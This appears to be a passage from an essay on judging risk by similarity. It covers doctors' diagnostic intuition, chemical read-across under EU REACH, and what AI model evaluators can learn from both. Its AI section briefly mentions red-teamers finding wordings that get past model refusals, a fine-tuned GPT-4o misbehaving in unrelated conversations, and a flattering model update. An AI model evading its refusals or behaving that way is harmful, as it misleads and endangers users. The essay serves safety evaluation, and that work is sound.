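In Li's version of structured reflection, residents wrote down their first diagnosis, the findings for and against it, and those they would expect but didn't see. They did the same for any alternatives before deciding. Li and colleagues report no significant improvement. But among residents who had read about dengue, accuracy rose from 43% to 65% on measles and from 52% to 78% on typhoid. The group of 23 was too small to show whether gains of that size were real. In the control group, accuracy on typhoid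 fell from 83% to 70% after reflection, which could also be chance.

Other results are modest. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) combined 26 studies and found small improvements. The experiment reported in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* found no benefit, perhaps because students know too little for reflection to help. Speed isn't a reliable sign of error either, since Staal, Alsma and colleagues found that residents took 115 seconds over correct diagnoses and 129 over wrong ones. Making doctors slow down every time would mostly delay correct diagnoses.

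Courses that warn doctors about bias have made them more aware of it without lowering their error rates. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tested teaching doctors about the diseases instead. At eight Brazilian hospitals, 91 second-year residents spent two hours on cases of either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. They compared the possible diagnoses, listed the features that distinguish them, and checked their lists against experts' lists. A week later, the residents saw a case of either hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, followed by cases of other diseases that resembled each of the two.

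When the earlier case could mislead them, residents who had practised on that group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, and those who had practised on the other group scored 0.24 (95% range for the difference, 0.05 to 0.27). When it couldn't, the practice made no significant difference (0.36 and 0.41). An editorial on the trial, *Approach to making the availability heuristic less available*, objects to the word "immunised", because the training may have made the diagnoses easier without changing how the residents reason. That distinction hardly matters to a patient. The bigger limitations are that the cases were on paper, nobody tested the residents more than a week later, and even the trained group got most of the answers wrong.

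### What experts see

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or blocks on a slope, while the doctoral students grouped them by the physical principle needed to solve them. The doctoral students might put a spring problem with a slope problem because conservation of energy solves both, and separate two slope problems that need different laws. These two ways of sorting match Gentner's distinction between surface and structural likeness, and the doctoral students' results suggest that people can learn to see structural likeness.

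Expert doctors still rely on surface resemblance more than experts in physics do. In a dermatology study, Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that experts made a significant share of their errors on slides that residents found fairly easy. The pattern fitted accidental confusion with similar earlier examples better than a failure to master complicated rules. Experts also predicted only 11% to 60% of their colleagues' errors. The physics students could take their time over problems with a known underlying principle, whereas a rash has to be recognised from its appearance. Expertise in a visual task may consist partly of a large store of examples, some of which would produce false matches.

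The best way to use those examples may change with training. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found that medical students who had not yet worked with patients did better when they relied on similarity, especially on unusual cases, while residents did better when they analysed the features. The student group had only 12 people, but it makes sense that someone who can't yet analyse a case well does better to copy a good example.

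### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman was known for studying how intuition fails, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and nurses whose snap judgements were good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to find where they disagreed and ended up agreeing on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. People who predict political events many years ahead meet neither condition, but experienced nurses on wards for premature babies meet both and can sometimes recognise an infection before a blood test detects it.

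Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. He was often right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease himself.

They don't accept confidence as a substitute for these conditions. Staal, Alsma and colleagues' study of residents supports this, since differences in average confidence accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy between residents.

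### People who test AI models

All of this evidence comes from doctors, nurses and students, so it may not apply to people who test AI models.

Testers get excellent feedback on some questions. A red-teamer who guesses that a certain wording will get past a model's refusals can find out in seconds, and an engineer who suspects a bug in a model's code can often settle the question by running it. Someone who has done this hundreds of times has probably learned real cues, and their hunches deserve some weight. But while measles looks much the same from year to year, a developer can retrain a model's refusals between versions, so hunches learned on the old model may not apply to the new one. A few quick trials on the new model would show whether they do.

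Judgements about a model's manner fall somewhere in between. The OpenAI testers who felt the GPT-4o update was slightly off had used earlier versions, and public reaction to a new version can arrive within days. But the effect of a long, flattering conversation on a vulnerable person may take months to show, and the testers might never hear about it.

Testers get almost no feedback on their judgements about catastrophic misuse. Suppose a tester clears 40 models over a career, and each has an independent 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe. The chance that none does is 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 67%. A tester who cleared every model without examining it would therefore probably have a perfect record, and so would a very careful one. If a tester instead calls a model dangerous and the developer restricts it, nobody finds out whether the danger was real. The biologists whose forecasts about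 AI and virology were at least five years out had a similar problem, because such forecasts are rarely settled quickly enough to learn from.

Tests of individual steps can supply some of the missing feedback. Testers can learn within hours or days whether a model can break into a practice network, and they can learn from a laboratory trial whether beginners can grow cells with its help. But Kahneman and Klein warn that experts are often skilled at some tasks in their field and not at others. A tester who is very good at predicting whether a model can write a working exploit may be no better than anyone else at predicting whether criminals will use it.

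The dengue arithmetic also applies here. If 95 of every 100 models that resemble a safe reference model are safe, a tester who always relies on the resemblance will be right 95% of the time. That record would look like skill, but the tester would have called all five dangerous models safe. Counting correct answers isn't enough, because calling a dangerous model safe is much worse than calling a safe model dangerous.

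The Brazilian exercise suggests a better form of practice. Researchers can build pairs of models that look alike but differ in a known way. Betley's team, for example, built two models that both wrote insecure code, but only one behaved badly elsewhere. Testers could examine such pairs, write down what would tell them apart, and get the answer immediately. To test whether this works, researchers could give the practice to half of a group of testers, then show everyone a favourable report on a reference model and ask them to judge several new models that resemble it, some of them dangerous.

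## Chemicals: predicting toxicity from similar substances

Toxicologists often estimate an untested chemical's hazard from tested chemicals that resemble it, a method called *read-across*. Laboratories have tested thousands of chemicals, so researchers can hide a known result, predict it from similar chemicals and count the mistakes. Nobody has done this on a similar scale for doctors' hunches or for judgements about AI models.

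The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to supply safety data on the substances they make or import, and it treats animal testing as a last resort. Cartlidge (2025) reports in *Grouping and read-across (human health)* that about 75% of the files companies submit use read-across for at least one property. Cartlidge works at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which checks those files.

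### How a company makes the case

The tested chemical, called the *source substance*, corresponds to a reference model. The untested one is called the *target substance*. ECHA's *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017) describes how the agency's experts judge a comparison between the two. The third edition of the OECD's *Guidance on Grouping of Chemicals* covers similar topics and adds newer kinds of biological evidence and ways to measure how well read-across performs.

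A company first names the property it wants to predict, because ECHA assesses each property separately. It then chooses a single source substance or defines a group of related ones. Next it has to explain why the shared structure should produce the same effect, because ECHA considers structural similarity alone "not sufficient". The company can argue that the body turns both substances into the same compound, or that different compounds act in the same way.

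Richarz, a researcher at the European Commission, gives an example of such an explanation. Certain alcohols with three to six carbon atoms do little harm themselves, but an enzyme turns them into reactive products that damage the liver. The group's safe dose can therefore be based on its most harmful member, 2-propen-1-ol.

The company also puts the data in a table. The figures in this made-up example are the daily doses, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, at which liver damage begins.

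| Substance | Carbon atoms | Short study | 90-day study |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| L | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| M (target) | 5 | 80 | Not done |
| N | 6 | 160 | 40 |

The doses double with each additional carbon atom, so the pattern predicts 20 for M. A more cautious company could use K's figure of 5 as a worst case. M's own short study matters because M fits the pattern on at least that one test. If the study had shown kidney damage instead, it would have cast doubt on the explanation.

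The company must then address the differences between the substances, including impurities, which can strongly affect toxicity. ECHA's experts also ask how the company chose the source substance and whether another similar substance would have given a different answer. They score each part of the case from 1 to 5, and each part must generally score at least 3, so a very close structural match can't make up for a missing explanation. *A Scheme for the Assessment and Definition of Tolerable Uncertainty in Read-Across* similarly rates the uncertainty from seven separate factors.

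Predicting that a substance is harmless needs its own explanation. ECHA notes that there is typically no mechanism to support such a claim, so the company has to show, for example, that the substance never reaches the organ it might damage. An AI developer that judges a new model safe by comparing it with earlier ones is also predicting the absence of an effect.

### Calculating similarity

Software usually measures the similarity of two molecules by listing the structural features of each and comparing the lists. The *Tanimoto coefficient* is the number of features the two molecules share, divided by the number present in either. If one has *a* features, the other has *b*, and they share *c*, the coefficient is *c*/(*a* + *b* − *c*).

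| Feature | New chemical | Substance P | Substance Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene ring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hydroxyl group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chlorine atom | Yes | Yes | No |
| Methyl group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nitro group | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bromine atom | No | No | Yes |
| Similarity to new chemical | – | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

P is the closer match, but if the nitro group causes the harm, Q is the better guide. A program that considers only matches of 0.7 or more would ignore Q. The coefficient gives every feature the same weight, whether or not it is relevant to risk.

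Regulators can correct for this when they know the mechanism. Cartlidge gives the example of chemicals related to the blood thinner warfarin. Some look more like warfarin than others, but they act similarly, by blocking an enzyme that recycles vitamin K. Human data on warfarin show harm to unborn children that the standard animal test doesn't readily detect, so comparing a new substance of this kind with warfarin may be more reliable than testing it on animals.

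### Checking predictions against known results

Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues ran the largest of these checks in *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR)* (2018). They gathered hazard data on 80,908 chemicals and built two versions of an automated read-across program.

The simple version finds the most similar chemical known to have a given hazard and the most similar one known not to have it. It turns the two similarity scores into a probability that the new chemical has the hazard, and makes no prediction when that probability is inconclusive. The full version uses the most similar hazardous and harmless chemicals for 74 properties, along with what is already known about the chemical itself.

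Luechtefeld and colleagues tested the simple version by leaving out one chemical at a time and predicting its hazard from the rest. They tested the full version by training on 80% of the chemicals and predicting the other 20%, and repeated this five times. They compared the results with how often a second animal test agreed with the first. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of hazardous chemicals correctly identified as hazardous, and the second is the share of harmless ones correctly identified as harmless.

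| Hazard | Repeat animal test | Simple version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by mouth | 87% / 97% | 80% / 64% | 94% / 86% |
| Poisoning through the skin | 65% / 91% | 80% / 69% | 89% / 94% |
| Eye irritation | 75% / 92% | 81% / 51% | 99% / 70% |
| Skin allergy | 70% / 95% | 80% / 50% | 80% / 96% |

The animal tests were less repeatable than one might expect. *Variability of animal studies for acute toxicity, skin sensitization, and mechanistic responses* (Kleinstreuer, 2019) reports repeatability of about 72% to 84% across six kinds of test. So when a prediction based on similar substances disagrees with a single animal test, the test may be wrong.

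The simple version caught about 80% of hazardous chemicals, mainly because Luechtefeld and colleagues had set its cut-offs to achieve this. Those cut-offs also led to many false alarms, and the simple version made no prediction for 12% to 27% of chemicals, depending on the hazard. The full version did better than a repeat animal test on poisoning through the skin and on skin allergy. On eye irritation, it caught more irritants than a repeat animal test but wrongly flagged 30% of harmless chemicals. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the proportions of hazardous and harmless chemicals classified correctly, was about 84% for eye irritation, the same as for the animal test. Over the six most used tests, *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* reports balanced accuracy of 87% for the program and 81% for repeat animal tests.

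Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading because about 94% of the chemicals in the simple version's eye-damage data were hazardous. A program that labeled every chemical hazardous would have beaten the simple version's 79% without correctly identifying any of the harmless ones.

### Is the comparison with animals fair?

The paper's title describes the program as "outperforming animal test reproducibility", but the comparison has weaknesses. The known hazards came from official classifications, some of which companies had reached by read-across, so the program was partly predicting other people's judgements of similarity. These classifications can also combine several studies with expert opinion, which makes them more consistent than the single animal tests in the comparison. Luechtefeld and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why the program could do better than a repeat test.

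The full version also had the advantage of using a chemical's other known hazards. Skin corrosion, for example, strongly predicts eye irritation. A newly invented chemical may have no record of such hazards. The researchers also calculated the similarity features from all the data before dividing the chemicals into training and test groups, which could have made the results look somewhat better than they should.

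The program gave yes-or-no answers that didn't indicate potency, and it did not yet cover reproductive toxicity, which the paper calls the main challenge under REACH. Food Packaging Forum's *Computational method outperforms animal tests* reports that Mike Rasenberg, then head of computational assessment at ECHA, called the paper "a good initiative" but added that "we can't yet do all toxicology with a computer". The results are still useful for screening. Australia has since included the method in its chemicals legislation, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

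Newer work suggests that it helps to know when substances are too different to compare. *Methodological Challenges in the Application of QSAR Models for Chemical Prioritization* describes a program that predicts whether pollutants activate a particular receptor in cells. Its accuracy was 90% on an outside set of chemicals, but fell to 72.5% when the researchers included predictions the program had marked as unreliable.

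Training on similar compounds can also work better than training on a larger, more varied set. *Prediction of Ocular Toxicity of Prostaglandin F2α Analogs* found that models trained on 350 close relatives of one drug family did better than models trained on 6,187 varied compounds. However, its test set had only 18 non-toxic compounds, so each one misclassified lowered the share correctly identified as non-toxic by 5.6 percentage points. Other researchers group chemicals by what they do to cells. The review *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* concludes that such groups often predict toxicity more reliably than groups based on structure alone.

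### Activity cliffs

Some very similar chemicals have very different effects. Methanol has one carbon atom and ethanol has two. The same liver enzyme starts to break down both, but the body turns ethanol into acetic acid, which it can use, and methanol into formic acid, which can cause blindness.

Chemists call a pair like this an *activity cliff*, although *Advances in exploring activity cliffs* (Stumpfe, Hu and Bajorath, 2020) defines the term more narrowly, as two similar compounds whose potency against one biological target differs greatly. *MolCompass* describes two compounds with the same core. One binds to the estrogen receptor, and the other, which has an added fluorine atom, does not. A prediction program correctly gave the inactive compound an 82.3% chance of being inactive, but failed to detect the difference between the two.

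How common cliffs are depends on the target and on how researchers count them. *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* counted compounds for which at least one other compound was over 90% similar but at least ten times more or less potent. The share ranged from 7% to 52%, depending on the target. *PAD4-DB*, which covers compounds that block a single enzyme, counted pairs instead and required a hundredfold difference in potency. Of 12,071 very similar pairs, 94 (0.8%) qualified.

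The researchers found 94 such pairs. They would have expected about 1,225 if similarity were unrelated to potency, so similarity was very informative overall. But when they shuffled potencies only among compounds with the same core, they expected 101. Nearly all the reduction in severe cliffs therefore came from sharing a core, and closer resemblance among compounds with the same core added almost nothing.

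If AI models were like this, a shared training history would be good evidence, but similar benchmark scores within a product line would add little. Models can have cliffs too, where a small change has a large effect, as when brief training on insecure code made GPT-4o misbehave in unrelated conversations.

### Why ECHA rejects comparisons

The rejection rate depends on the stage at which companies use read-across. A company may propose to test one substance and apply the result to others. *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance* (2016) found that ECHA had approved 50 of 81 such proposals at least in part. Cartlidge cites a later analysis in which about half were accepted. Approval at this stage means only that the plan is plausible, and the company still has to check the comparison once it has the data.

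When ECHA examines completed files, it often finds that the read-across doesn't meet the legal requirements. Cartlidge cites poor documentation, unclear identity of the substances, weak explanations, low-quality source studies, and missing data on how the body absorbs and breaks down the chemicals. In many cases the company has no data on the target substance, so ECHA can't tell whether it fits the pattern. If ECHA rejects the comparison, it asks for the missing data on each substance.

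ECHA accepted proposals more often when they included "bridging" data, such as the short study of substance M in the example above, and when they used a group of substances rather than a single comparison. Acceptance also depended on the hazard. In one case, ECHA accepted an analogue for a 90-day study in mammals but not for a study of earthworms.

These rates measure how often companies convinced the regulator. They are not error rates, since a badly documented prediction can still be correct.

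### What AI evaluators have and lack

Read-across is testable because the company has to give a causal explanation that evidence could contradict, the company can compare several substances, and researchers can count errors using known results.

AI evaluators sometimes give a causal reason. Anthropic discounted Claude Haiku 5.5's skill with RNA because the model struggled with design, a claim that a test could disprove. Google didn't explain in its model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash why the model's better coding and tool use shouldn't matter. ECHA would probably have scored Google's case "not acceptable in its current form", which it uses when better explanation or evidence might make a case acceptable.

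Evaluators also have several models to compare, though far fewer than toxicologists have chemicals. For groups of widely used chemicals, ECHA's rule of thumb is that 30% to 50% of the more demanding studies should come from the registered substances themselves. Google fully tested three of seven Gemini models, or 43%, which is within that range. However, under the legal text in REACH Online's *Grouping of substances and read-across approach*, companies predict "by interpolation" within a group. Unlike Substance M, which has tested neighbours on both sides, a new AI model that is stronger than its predecessors has them on only one.

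AI evaluators mostly lack a shared record of known results. Luechtefeld and colleagues could count errors because REACH makes companies' safety data public. AI developers publish many general benchmark scores but far fewer hazard scores. They also tend to skip the full test on models they clear by comparison, so a mistake may never be found. Anthropic's automated tests of Claude Opus 4.1, which its policy didn't require, are a useful exception.

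Developers could run a small version of the same check on models they have already tested fully. They would hide one model's hazard results, have staff predict from the other models whether it crossed a threshold, and compare the prediction with the results. Twenty correct predictions with no errors would still be compatible with an error rate of about 14%, even if the models were independent, which members of one family are not. The set would also need to include models that did cross a threshold, because developers can't measure how often the method misses dangerous models by testing it only on safe ones.
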